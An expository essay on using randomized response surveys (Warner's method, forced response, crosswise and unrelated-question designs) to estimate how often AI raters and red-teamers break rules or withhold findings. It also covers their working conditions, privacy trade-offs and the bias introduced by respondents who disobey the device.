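# Randomized response for honest reports from AI raters and red-teamers

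## Why raters and red-teamers may hide failures, and what randomized response offers them

Randomized response is a survey method for questions that people have reason to answer falsely. Each respondent privately uses a chance device, such as a die, and the outcome determines how they should answer. The surveyor never sees the roll, so a single answer reveals little about the person who gave it. But the surveyor knows the odds and can use them with the whole group's answers to estimate how common the behavior is. Stanley Warner proposed the method in *Randomized Response* in 1965 for subjects that people keep quiet about out of modesty, fear of looking bigoted, or reluctance to confide in strangers.

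Raters label, compare or score the outputs of an AI system. Red-teamers try to make such a system misbehave to find its faults. Both do work that outsiders can't easily check, and both may have broken rules or seen failures that it would harm them to admit.

### Who does the work

Large developers keep some salaried red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes growing efforts to move the work to outside vendors, often overseas, and to crowdworkers, invited experts and volunteers. Salaried staff have the most secure jobs of these groups, but according to the essay, they may be unable to refuse a request, and non-disclosure agreements may keep them from raising concerns in public.

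Much rating runs through contractors as well. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, managed about 1,800 people who rated and labeled for Google's AI products in early 2025, according to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025). Other raters find jobs on crowd platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients post small tasks and individuals pick them up. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues held design sessions about warnings for disturbing tasks with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform representatives. The workers wanted clear and specific warnings, while the designers worried that too much detail would deter people. The researchers met each participant separately, partly because workers might not feel safe speaking in front of task designers.

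With so many firms involved, it is not always clear who employs a rater. Google told Eidelson that Hitachi employs the GlobalLogic raters and is responsible for their conditions. In April 2026, the US labor board ruled that Google is a joint employer of a different group, writers and design analysts supplied by Accenture Flex. Google can now contest that ruling in court, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) explains. A rater deciding whether to admit something may therefore have to consider a staffing agency, a vendor and a technology company, any of which might be able to end the job.

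Developers depend on what raters and red-teamers report. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, raters' judgments push a model toward some answers and away from others. A rater who skips the fact-check and approves a false answer trains the model to favor that answer. Companies cite red-team reports as evidence that a product is safe to release, but a report with no serious findings can mean that the system withstood the attacks, that the red-teamers stopped attacking, or that they kept quiet about what they found.

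### What they might have to hide

Some breaches are the worker's own doing, as when a rater has an AI write the ratings or skips a required check to finish sooner. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site 404 Media, describes contractors who were removed from OpenAI projects for using AI to review ChatGPT conversations, a job meant to supply human judgment. One contractor called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP." Other contractors check the ratings for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their guidelines forbid them to tell a colleague what raised the suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide. If the project's managers, who could dismiss a rater for using AI, sent out a questionnaire about it, the rater could reasonably take it for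 another detection tool.

Other breaches happen under pressure, as when a supervisor tells raters to hurry, to judge material they do not understand or to let bad outputs through. The best recent figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, for which the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Twenty percent said that they received tasks without adequate training several times a day, and another 26% said that this happened several times a week.

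In the interviews, a rater at the vendor Telus described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that could run for three hours. A contractor on Google projects recalled a manager warning that raters would lose their jobs unless they worked faster. A former worker at the platform Outlier did adversarial probing in two-hour slots and earned nothing if the AI had not failed by the end. This gives red-teamers a reason to report a doubtful failure as a real one.

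The organizers piloted the questionnaire with union members and spread it through social media and worker networks. Respondents chose whether to answer, and the union has a stake in high figures, so the percentages are weak evidence about raters in general. The individual accounts of time limits, though, are specific and similar across several employers.

Google's guidelines used to let raters skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024 Google reportedly told GlobalLogic to end that option, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. A rater who then scores a medical answer without understanding it has followed instructions but still produced a bad rating. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said that raters who did not know something were told to ask Gemini,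 Google's own model, and move on. Asking a model would have been grounds for dismissal on the OpenAI projects.

A rater who discloses a breach of this kind can be blamed for it, because the rating carries their name, and the admission also accuses whoever gave the order. That supervisor can retaliate, and so can the vendor, which may fear losing its contract if the client learns how its ratings are produced.

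The remaining sensitive facts are things a worker found or suffered and did not report. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. One outsourced red-teamer said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the blue team, the defenders, should win, to avoid trouble later. Another red-teamer's team was testing weather-prediction software, and it fabricated disaster warnings and paused the sensors that fed the system. Leaders at first saw this as material for a social media promotion. Then they grew furious and ordered the team to stop attacking, and the team disabled the features its attacks relied on, although the defenders could not repair the flaw. Such hints are hard to ignore when red-teamers have low rank. On one government project six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and on another the whole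 red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Seventeen interviews, with some participants recruited by others, show that this sort of pressure occurs, but not how often. A survey would have to measure its frequency.

Raters and red-teamers may also leave harm to themselves unreported. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier studies in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts after hours of playing malicious characters. Shame can keep workers silent even when nobody threatens them, but some also fear losing their jobs. One rater with post-traumatic stress told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that complaining about disturbing content could mean being "let go at any moment." If a worker discloses a withheld finding, the people who can punish them include the boss who wanted a clean result, the client who paid for the test and,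 where a non-disclosure agreement applies, the company's lawyers.

### Google's contracted raters in 2025

Events at GlobalLogic show why raters may fear reprisal. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that on January 21, 2025, Ricardo Levario and other union members used the company's internal social channels to send coworkers a questionnaire about pay and working conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned use of those channels during working hours. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. The head of human resources replied at 8:59 on a Monday morning, and by one o'clock Levario no longer had a job. Levario told Eidelson that management's stated reason was a violation of the new policy.

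GlobalLogic later fired a second rater, Michael Bailey, after a team leader got into a private union chat and found Bailey's recording of a disciplinary meeting. One of their colleagues described a "culture of fear" to Fraizer, in which people learned they had been laid off when their logins failed on Monday morning.

More dismissals came in August. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors say they lost their jobs without warning, and that workers allege this was part of an effort to silence protest over pay and conditions. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, which summarizes WIRED's reporting, adds the workers' allegation that GlobalLogic had been replacing experienced raters with cheaper ones.

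The union and its members took several of these disputes to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that protects employees who act together over working conditions. NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), the docket of a charge from February 2025, lists alleged retaliation and coercive rules. A second docket with the same title, from May, concerns an alleged unlawful discharge, and NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025) lists another charge of retaliation, from December. None of the three dockets records a ruling on these accusations. The layoffs may have been meant to save money rather than to retaliate, since GlobalLogic had already cut hundreds of raters in the first months of the year.

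Which reading is right hardly matters for the honesty of a survey. A rater who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after a questionnaire went round will be careful with the next one, whatever the labor board decides. The episode also shows a limit of any method that disguises answers. Levario's trouble came from circulating a survey, and randomizing the answers cannot hide that someone sent out a questionnaire or filled one in.

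### Warner's idea

Suppose that 40 of 400 raters have broken the rules by letting an AI write their ratings. This rule-breaking is the sensitive trait, the fact that a respondent may want to hide. Its prevalence, the share of the group that has it, is 10%. The surveyor does not know this figure and wants to find it out.

The obvious approach is direct questioning, in which each rater is asked openly. Suppose that half of the 40 raters who used AI deny it. Those 20 denials are false negatives, and the survey puts prevalence at 5%. There may also be false positives, because a rater who never used AI may misread the question, click the wrong box or have some motive to say yes. These errors can offset each other, so a plausible total doesn't prove that the individual answers were honest. If 18 of the 360 rule-abiding raters also said yes, the survey would record 38 admissions, close to the true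 40, although nearly half came from raters who had never used AI.

Warner observed that people evade questions whose answers reveal too much. Some refuse to take part, and others answer falsely. Interviewers usually respond by trying harder to win trust, but Warner doubted that this could achieve much with strangers and proposed asking for less information instead. In the original design, the respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. The spinner points to one of two letters, each standing for a group, and the respondent says only whether it points to their own group.

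A die works equally well. Each of the 400 raters rolls one in private. Those who roll one through five consider the statement "I have let an AI write my ratings," and those who roll a six consider "I have never let an AI write my ratings." Each rater says "yes" if the statement is true and "no" if it is false, and tells nobody which statement it was.

If everyone follows the instructions, about 33 of the 40 rule-breakers roll a one to a five and say "yes." About 60 of the 360 others also say "yes," because they rolled a six and can truthfully say that they never used AI. The surveyor therefore counts about 93 "yes" answers. There would have been about 67 if nobody had broken the rule, and about 333 if everybody had. Since 93 is a tenth of the way from 67 to 333, the surveyor estimates that 10% broke the rule. The calculation corrects for the 60 "yes" answers from people who never used AI,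 so they are not false positives.

Randomized response gives the rater plausible deniability, the ability to say credibly that an incriminating answer came from chance. Of the 93 raters who said "yes," about 60 had kept the rule. But the protection is only partial. A manager who obtained the individual answers would start with a one in ten chance that any given rater had broken the rule. A "yes" would raise that to a little over one in three and a "no" would lower it to one in forty-six, so "no" remains the safer answer. The die also adds noise, so the surveyor needs a larger sample for the same precision.

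Warner's 1965 comparisons with direct questioning assumed that everyone would tell the truth under randomized response. Warner described the results as potential gains, which depended on how much people actually cooperated, and called whether they would cooperate "primarily an empirical question."

The method also suits some of the raters' secrets better than others. It works well for a question about raters' own AI use, because the developer needs to know how many of them use it. It can also show how many raters were told to rush, without any of them having to name a supervisor. It helps less with unreported findings. Learning that a tenth of red-teamers have withheld a serious flaw is alarming and useful, but it doesn't reveal the flaw. In a team of four interns, even a group figure comes close to identifying someone.

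### Respondents with a stake in the result

Warner's reasoning fits a respondent who will tell the truth if it stays private. For example, a red-teamer whose boss hinted that the defenders should win may want the episode on record and keep silent only because she fears retaliation. Using a die to randomize her answer could get her to report it, provided that she trusts the die to protect her and does not suspect the survey software of logging the roll.

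A contractor who has been letting an AI write the ratings, by contrast, gains nothing from an accurate figure. A high figure could lead to stricter auditing or make the vendor lose its contract, and he could then lose his job. He wants the survey to find no problem, so even perfect secrecy gives him no reason to answer honestly, and he can say "no" whatever the die shows.

Other respondents gain from a high figure. Raters in a dispute over task times can use a statistic showing that most of them must rush, so a rater who is unsure whether last month's instruction counted as pressure may answer "yes." Respondents to the union's 2025 survey had this incentive, though nothing suggests that any of them made things up. A chance device would not remove the incentive, and it would make an exaggerated "yes" as deniable as a true one.

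The same person can hold more than one of these positions. A rater might deny using an AI on her own initiative, then gladly report in the next question that a supervisor told her to ask Gemini. Both questions are about nearly the same act, but admitting that she chose to use an AI could get her fired, while reporting the supervisor's instruction supports her complaint about the job.

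## The estimator when everyone follows the instructions

Suppose for now that all 400 raters answer exactly as the chance device directs. Some won't, and the next section covers how that affects the estimate. If they all do, the surveyor can estimate prevalence from the scrambled answers knowing only the device's odds. Those odds also determine how much each answer reveals about the rater who gave it, so making the estimate more precise gives each rater less protection.

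### From "yes" answers to an estimate

The prevalence is π. The device selects the statement "I have let an AI write my ratings" with probability p and the opposite statement with probability 1 − p.

Rule-breakers, a share π of the group, say "yes" with chance p, and everyone else does so with chance 1 − p. The overall chance of a "yes," written λ, is therefore

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)π.

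As π goes from 0 to 1, λ moves in a straight line from 1 − p to p. The surveyor knows p and observes λ̂, the share of raters who actually said "yes." Putting λ̂ in place of λ and solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π̂ = (λ̂ + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

The die in the earlier example had p = 5/6. From here on, each rater draws a card from a full pack instead. Spades select the second statement and the other three suits select the first, so p = 0.75. On average, 30 of the 40 rule-breakers and 90 of the 360 others say "yes". That makes 120 "yes" answers out of 400, so λ̂ = 0.30 and the estimate is (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.10, which is the true proportion of rule-breakers.

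A single survey is unlikely to match the true value this closely, but the estimator is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. It fails only at p = 1/2, where everyone is equally likely to answer "yes", the denominator is zero, and the answers contain no information about π. At p = 1 the method is direct questioning. Warner described moving p from 1 toward 1/2 as shifting the burden of cooperation from the respondent to the interviewer, who must find more people to question.

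### How far off the estimate is likely to be

The observed share λ̂ has variance λ(1 − λ)/n, where n is the number of respondents. The estimator divides by 2p − 1, which magnifies the errors. Nayak and Adeshiyan (2007), in *On Randomized Response Surveys of Binary Characteristics Using Polychotomous Response Variables*, write the resulting variance as a sum:

Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²).

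The first term is ordinary sampling error. A sample of raters may include too many or too few rule-breakers, which would also affect direct questioning even if everyone told the truth. The second term comes from the cards, because raters will not draw spades exactly a quarter of the time. With p = 0.75, each extra "yes" adds two rule-breakers to the estimate.

For 400 raters and a prevalence of 10%, the first term is 0.000225 and the second is 0.001875. The square root of their sum gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for direct questioning with honest answers. A 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 10% runs from about 1% to 19%, so the surveyor could hardly tell a rare problem from one that affects almost a fifth of the raters.

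Warner's illustration used a trait that half the population has. With p = 0.75, a standard error of 5 points requires 400 respondents, compared with 100 for direct questioning. The ratio is larger for rarer traits, because sampling error shrinks as π falls while the noise from the device stays the same. At a prevalence of 10%, the surveyor would need more than nine times as many raters, about 3,700, to match the precision of 400 honest direct answers.

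Direct answers may be dishonest. Denials cut the direct estimate to 5% in the earlier example, and questioning more people doesn't remove that error. With 400 raters, randomized response typically has an error almost as large. With 1,600, its standard error falls to 2.3 points, making it clearly more accurate. Warner found the same dependence on sample size in an example where 60% of people have the trait, a tenth of those people deny it under direct questioning, and p is 0.6. The randomized method had 1.62 times the mean squared error of direct questioning with 1,000 respondents, but 0.84 times with 2,000.

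If the 400 raters are the vendor's whole workforce, there is no sampling error, but the cards still add noise. Although exactly 40 raters have broken the rule, the number of "yes" answers varies around 120 with a standard deviation of nearly 9, because each rater's answer depends on the card they draw. That leaves a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points in the estimated share of rule-breakers. Surveying the whole workforce is therefore only slightly more precise than surveying a sample of 400 from a much larger one.

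### How much one answer reveals

With p = 0.75, a rule-breaker says "yes" 75% of the time and any other rater 25% of the time, so a "yes" is three times as likely from a rule-breaker. If a manager knows that 10% of raters broke the rule, one rater's "yes" should raise the odds that this rater did from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a rise in probability from 10% to 25%. A "no" should lower the probability to about 3.6%.

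Such figures depend on what the manager believed beforehand. If he thought there was an even chance that a particular rater was using AI, her "yes" would raise his estimate to 75%. The ratio p/(1 − p) is three in both cases, so it is a better measure of the protection itself.

Computer scientists have built a general standard on this ratio, called differential privacy. In the original version, a trusted collector holds everyone's true data and adds noise before publishing results. *Bipartite Randomized Response Mechanism for Local Differential Privacy* (2025) contrasts this with the local version, which needs no trusted collector because each person's data are scrambled before anyone else receives them. A method satisfies local differential privacy at level ε if, for every possible answer y and every pair of true values x and x′,

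Pr(answer y, given truth x) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer y, given truth x′).

A smaller ε means more protection, and at ε = 0 the answer reveals nothing. In Warner's design with p above 1/2, the largest ratio between the two probabilities is p/(1 − p), so ε = ln(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.75 that is ln 3, about 1.1. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) treats this condition as a formal statement of plausible deniability. The guarantee covers only the answer itself. It doesn't protect a rater who has told a colleague what she did, or whose card the survey software can see.

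Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, use randomized response to illustrate how each gain in accuracy requires giving up some privacy. For the 400 raters, at p = 0.6, a "yes" would raise a manager's belief from 10% to only 14%, but the standard error would be over 12 points. At p = 0.9, the standard error would be 2.4 points, but a "yes" would raise the belief to 50%. Abowd and Schmutte stress that the mathematics of privacy determines which combinations of accuracy and privacy are available, but not which one to choose. The choice depends on how much people value each.

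One way to choose p is to set the level of protection first. Bose (2013), in *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys*, shows how to find the most precise device that keeps any answer from shifting an observer's belief by more than a stated amount, whatever the true prevalence. By this calculation, p = 0.75 allows a shift of at most 27 percentage points, for example from about 37% to about 63%. Limiting the shift to 10 points would require a p of about 0.6, with the loss of precision just described.

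### Asking the same people again

Suppose the vendor repeats the survey every month and each rater draws a new card each time. Each "yes" triples the odds that the rater broke the rule, and each "no" divides them by three. A manager who starts out 10% sure that a rater broke the rule would be 50% sure after two "yes" answers in a row and 90% sure after four. Over a year, a rule-breaker would typically give nine "yes" answers and three "no" answers. Together these have the same effect as six "yes" answers, which would leave the manager about 99% sure.

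In differential privacy terms, the values of ε add up across repeated answers. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) gives an extreme case with the same odds as the cards. If someone answers "yes" to the same question 75 times out of 100, the chance that the truth is "no" is less than one in 10²³. Several questions about nearly the same behavior in one questionnaire would expose a rater in the same way.

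Google built RAPPOR to collect statistics from Chrome users who had agreed to share them. RAPPOR scrambles the true value once, stores the result and reuses it in every later report, so an observer who averages many reports can learn the stored answer but not the true value. It also adds fresh noise to each report, because a stored answer that never changed could be used to track a user.

A rater could do something similar by noting her first answer and repeating it. But if she drew a new card because she had begun using AI in June, a switch in her answer would reveal the change. Software could manage the stored answers, but raters would then have to trust it.

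Reusing answers also keeps the estimate from improving over time, because the surveyor learns nothing new from repeated answers. After twelve rounds, the chance noise is still 4.3 points. Twelve rounds of fresh draws from the same 400 raters would reduce it to about 1.3, provided their behavior stayed the same, but would also expose the individual raters.

### Other ways to scramble an answer

Later researchers changed what respondents do with the device, partly to reduce the noise and partly to make the task more comfortable. *A Concise Theory of Randomized Response Techniques for Privacy and Confidentiality Protection* (Nayak, Adeshiyan and Zhang, 2016) shows that, whatever cards, spinners or wording a yes-or-no design uses, its statistics depend only on the chance a of a "yes" from someone with the trait and the chance b of a "yes" from someone without it. The estimated share of people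 with the trait is (λ̂ − b)/(a − b), its variance is λ(1 − λ)/(n(a − b)²), and a "yes" multiplies an observer's odds that the respondent has the trait by a/b. Warner's design has a = p and b = 1 − p.

In the **forced response** design, the device tells some respondents which answer to give, whatever the truth is. *How to Improve the Efficiency of Randomised Response Designs* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and van der Heijden, 2005) describes a version with two dice. A respondent who rolls a total of 2, 3 or 4 (probability 1/6) says "yes," one who rolls 11 or 12 (probability 1/12) says "no," and one who rolls 5 through 10 (probability 3/4) answers the sensitive question truthfully. So b is 1/6, and a is 3/4 + 1/6, or 11/12.

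*Plagiarism and cheating on exams* (Jann, 2011) gives an example in which half the respondents answer truthfully, a quarter must say "yes" and a quarter must say "no." This makes a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, the same as with the cards, so the two methods have the same noise and protection, although they feel quite different to use.

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues see another advantage in using two dice. Six of the eleven possible totals call for a truthful answer, so respondents may think the dice determine their answer nearly half the time, when it is actually a quarter of the time. The researchers recommend using this illusion to make people feel safer than they are. That seems a poor idea for red-teamers, whose job is to find hidden faults in systems and who may well work out the odds.

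**Unrelated question.** The device selects either the sensitive question or a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born between January and March. Suppose it selects the sensitive question three times in four, and a quarter of mothers have birthdays in those months. A rater without the sensitive trait says "yes" only if she gets the harmless question and her mother's birthday fits, so b = 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. For a rule-breaker, a = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. If the surveyor doesn't know how common the harmless trait is, they need a second sample with different odds, which adds noise. In a workplace survey, the harmless fact must also be one the employer cannot look up, unlike the rater's own birthday, which is probably in the personnel files.

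In the **crosswise model**, the respondent reads two statements, such as "I have let an AI write my ratings" and "My mother was born between January and March," and reveals only whether her answers to them are the same or different. A rule-breaker says "different" if her mother was born outside those months, which has a probability of 0.75, while someone who kept the rule says "different" if her mother was born within them, which has a probability of 0.25. "Different" therefore takes the place of "yes," and the estimator is Warner's with p = 0.75. *When to Protect* notes that the model is mathematically identical to one version of randomized response.

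The respondent needs no dice or cards, and neither answer sounds incriminating. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) says that these neutral answers make honesty easier, but that researchers consider the design more prone to random answering. The calculation also assumes that the two facts are unrelated, and it fails if exactly half the group has the harmless trait, for the same reason Warner's estimator fails at p = 1/2.

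The table compares these designs for 400 raters and a prevalence of 10%. The last row describes a forced-response design, in which a third of respondents must say "yes" and the rest answer truthfully.

| Design | "Yes" from a rule-breaker | "Yes" from another rater | Belief after a "yes" | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, p = 0.75 | 75% | 25% | 25% | 4.6 points |
| Crosswise ("different" counts as "yes") | 75% | 25% | 25% | 4.6 points |
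| Forced response, two dice | 92% | 17% | 38% | 2.9 points |
| Unrelated question | 81% | 6% | 59% | 2.3 points |
| Forced "yes" only | 100% | 33% | 25% | 3.7 points |

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues compared six designs while holding constant the chance that the device selects the sensitive question. Forced response and the unrelated-question design with known prevalence did best, and Warner's design was among the worst. Nayak and Adeshiyan reject such comparisons because the same chance protects respondents to different degrees in different designs.

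The raters' example supports the objection, because most of the apparent gain in efficiency over Warner's design came from protecting people less. If the surveyor raises Warner's p to about 0.85, a "yes" is as revealing as it is with the two dice, and the standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 2.9 for the dice. If p rises to about 0.93, a "yes" is as revealing as it is with the unrelated question, and Warner's design is slightly more precise, with a standard error of 2.1 points compared with 2.3.

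The same is true of Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues' advice to choose a harmless trait about as common as the sensitive one. With both at 10% and the other odds unchanged, the standard error falls to 2.0 points, but a "yes" would raise a manager's belief that the rater had broken the rule to 78%. Few raters who had kept the rule would say "yes," so those who had broken it would have little protection.

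Among designs that give equal protection, the best one depends on whether a "no" needs protecting too. Nayak and Adeshiyan consider only the more incriminating answer, which makes the forced "yes" in the last row the best design, since it gives the same 25% belief as the cards but a smaller error. However, its instructions never let a rule-breaker say "no," so a "no" proves that a rater who followed them kept the rule, and the design does not satisfy local differential privacy for any finite ε. In *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016), Holohan, Leith and Mason require protection for both answers and prove that Warner's symmetric design then has the smallest variance for any given ε. For a question about rule-breaking, where only "yes" is dangerous, the first criterion seems closer to what raters care about, but choosing the forced "yes" on that basis still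 assumes that rule-breakers will say "yes" every time.

### Small teams

With p = 0.75 and a prevalence of 10%, a random sample of 30 red-teamers gives a standard error of about 17 points. If the 30 are the entire team, the standard error is still about 16 points. Each "yes" moves the estimate by nearly 7 points, and the estimate has more than a one-in-four chance of falling below zero. Warner acknowledged that estimates could fall outside the range from 0 to 1 but called this a remote possibility in large samples. With the 400 raters, it would happen in about one survey in a hundred.

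A surveyor can report a negative estimate as zero, but doing so every time makes the results too high on average and no more informative. Nayak and colleagues point to exact confidence intervals as a better treatment of small samples. Even those can't help much on a team of four, where the only possible estimates are −50%, 0%, 50%, 100% and 150%.

The noise falls slowly as the group grows. A vendor with about 1,800 raters, as GlobalLogic had in early 2025, could bring it down to 2 points by surveying all of them. But a vendor that divided the 400 raters into ten teams of 40, to find out where rule-breaking was concentrated, would have an error of about 14 points for each team. Pooling several red teams gives a more useful figure but doesn't show which team has the problem.

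Small groups also make it easier to identify people from what happens after they report something. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) considers an employee who reports a concern confidentially to an outside auditor. The company never sees the report, but if only a few people knew about the problem, it can guess from the resulting audit who reported it. A red team that answers a randomized survey faces a similar risk if managers respond to a high figure by inspecting that team's work.

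Randomizing the follow-up offers less protection than it might seem to. Richter and Kusner study an auditor who sometimes picks a target at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. Suppose there are five possible targets, and the auditor wants the company's detection rate for any one report to exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points. Randomized response applied to the choice of target would then miss the most-reported target at least 70% of the time, compared with 80% for purely random audits. Richter and Kusner instead propose adding noise to a running count of reports, which did substantially better in their simulations. Even then, the guarantee covers only one report, and it weakens in proportion to the number of reports the same person files.

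## The estimator when some respondents disobey

Sometimes the device instructs a rater who has kept every rule to say "yes." Some raters will refuse because they dislike making a false confession or distrust the survey, and others will answer without following the instructions at all. The estimator subtracts the number of "yes" answers that chance should have produced, even if raters withheld some of them.

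To see how much this matters, suppose that each of the 400 raters rolls one die in a forced-response design. Those who roll a one say "yes," those who roll a six say "no," and everyone else answers truthfully. The chance of a "yes" is then

λ = 1/6 + (2/3)π, which gives the estimator π̂ = 1.5λ̂ − 0.25.

If everyone obeys, about 67 raters say "yes" because they rolled a one, and about 27 of the 40 rule-breakers say "yes" because they rolled a two to a five. The total is about 93, which gives an estimate of 10%.

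### Fixed answers and random ones

Suppose that a share s of the raters say "no" whatever they roll, and that they are as likely as anyone else to have broken the rule. These are self-protective "no" answers, and they change the expected estimate to

(1 − s)π − s/4.

With s = 0.2, a true rate of 10% reads as 3%. With s = 0.4, it reads as −4%.

Most of the error from raters who always say "no" comes from rule-keepers. A rule-breaker who always says "no" lowers the estimated number of rule-breakers by 1.25, and a rule-keeper who does so lowers it by 0.25. If 80 raters always say "no," about 8 of them are rule-breakers, who lower the estimate by 10. The other 72 are rule-keepers, who lower it by 18, so the estimate is 12 rule-breakers instead of 40.

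Denials by rule-breakers alone also lower the estimate. If 20 of the 40 rule-breakers always say "no" and everyone else obeys, the estimate is 3.75%. Direct questioning gave 5% with the same 20 denials.

In a milder form of disobedience, raters answer truthfully when the die tells them to but refuse to say "yes" when they roll a one. If a share r of all raters do this, the estimate is π − r/4. With a true rate of 10%, the estimate falls to zero at r = 0.4, even though every rule-breaker told to answer truthfully confessed. Cruyff, Böckenholt and colleagues (2008), in *Accounting for self-protective responses in randomized response data*, cite an early experiment in which about a quarter of respondents refused to give a "yes" that the device required. At that rate of refusal, the estimate would be about 4% instead of 10%.

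The size of the error depends on how many false "yes" answers the device requires. If a share s of raters always say "no," the estimate is (1 − s)π − sb/(a − b), where π is the true share with the trait, and a and b are the chances of a "yes" from people with and without it who follow the rules. If 20% of raters always said "no," the estimate would be −2% with the pack of cards and about 6% with the unrelated question, which seldom requires raters who follow the rules to say "yes." But the unrelated question also protected the raters less, so a surveyor who switches to it to reduce the error may get more denials.

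Now suppose that a share v always say "yes," as raters in a dispute over working conditions might. The expected estimate becomes

(1 − v)π + 1.25v.

If 5% of raters always say "yes", the estimate for a trait with a true prevalence of 10% rises to about 16%. About 16% of raters would have to always say "no" to lower the estimate by the same amount. When a trait is rare, each rater who always says "yes" therefore biases the estimate much more than each rater who always says "no".

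The two errors can also cancel. If 92 of the 400 raters always say "no" and 28 always say "yes," the expected estimate is exactly 10%, which is correct even though 30% of the raters ignored the die.

Random answering has a different effect. In Warner's design, suppose that a share g of respondents choose "yes" or "no" as if by tossing a coin. The expected estimate is

(1 − g)π + g/2,

whatever odds the surveyor chose for the device. The estimator treats the coin-tossers as a group in which half the people have the trait, so they pull the result toward 50%. If a fifth of the raters answer this way, a true 10% reads as 18%. The pull would be downward for a behavior that most people engage in. It follows that a randomized survey can report more of a rare offense than direct questioning does simply because people found the instructions confusing.

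### One count, several explanations

Suppose about 75 of the 400 raters say "yes," which gives an estimate of 3%. We would expect about that count if 3% broke the rule and everyone obeyed the die. We would also expect it if 10% broke the rule and a fifth of the raters always said "no," if 22% broke it and two-fifths always said "no," or if nobody broke it and about ten raters always said "yes."

The survey gives only one number, the share of "yes" answers, and each of these accounts has at least two unknowns, so the survey can't determine them all. Questioning more people would only estimate that share, here 75 in 400, more precisely. The ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover this uncertainty, because its formula assumes that every respondent obeys.

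A negative estimate is some evidence of disobedience, because obedient raters can produce one only by chance. An estimate of −4% from 400 raters means that 56 answered "yes". If nobody had broken the rule and everyone obeyed the survey's instructions, there would be 67 "yes" answers on average, and 56 or fewer about one time in twelve. That is suspicious but not conclusive. With 1,600 raters and the same estimate, the chance would be roughly one in 500, and disobedience would be a much better explanation. A surveyor who reports the estimate as zero discards this evidence.

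A 2004 survey by the Dutch Department of Social Affairs provides strong evidence of this kind. It asked 870 people on unemployment benefit about five kinds of rule-breaking, using two virtual dice and the forced-response rules described earlier. The first question was whether they had worked in the past year without reporting it. According to Cruyff and colleagues, 122 said "yes." The dice alone should have produced about 162, even if nobody had done any unreported work. The estimated share who had done so is therefore −6%, and chance would cause so large a shortfall less than once in a thousand surveys.

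The programmer of that survey had also set the virtual dice wrongly, so someone who had kept the rules said "yes" with probability 18.7% instead of 16.7%. If nobody had noticed, the estimate for the first question would have been about −3.5%. Even if every respondent obeys, the estimate will be off if the surveyor has the odds wrong.

### Two groups with different odds

Getting more information requires a change in the design. Clark and Desharnais (1998), in *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, randomly divide the sample into two groups and give them devices with different odds. Each device tells people either to answer truthfully or to say "yes," with no forced "no."

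They assume three kinds of respondent. A share π have the trait and follow the instructions, which means that they always say "yes." A share β lack the trait and follow the instructions, so they say "yes" only when forced to. The remaining share, γ = 1 − π − β, always say "no," and Clark and Desharnais call them cheaters. If pᵢ is the chance of a forced "yes" in group i, the "yes" rate in that group is

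λᵢ = π + pᵢβ.

Two groups give two equations, which are enough to find π and β:

β = (λ₂ − λ₁)/(p₂ − p₁), π = λ₁ − p₁β.

Note that π here covers only the people with the trait who obey, and the true prevalence may be higher.

Suppose 200 of the raters have a forced "yes" rate of 0.2 and the other 200 have a rate of 0.5, and that 24% of the first group and 45% of the second say "yes." Raising the forced "yes" rate from 0.2 to 0.5 should turn 30% of the obedient rule-keepers from "no" to "yes" and change nobody else's answer. The share who said "yes" is 21 points higher in the second group, so obedient rule-keepers make up 0.21/0.30 = 70% of the raters. In the first group, 20% of these rule-keepers are forced to say "yes," which accounts for 14 of the 24 points. The other 10 points come from obedient rule-breakers, who make up 10% of the raters. The remaining 20% are cheaters.

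An ordinary estimator would have given 5% for the first group and −10% for the second. Random assignment should have made the groups alike, so the difference between these estimates reveals the cheating.

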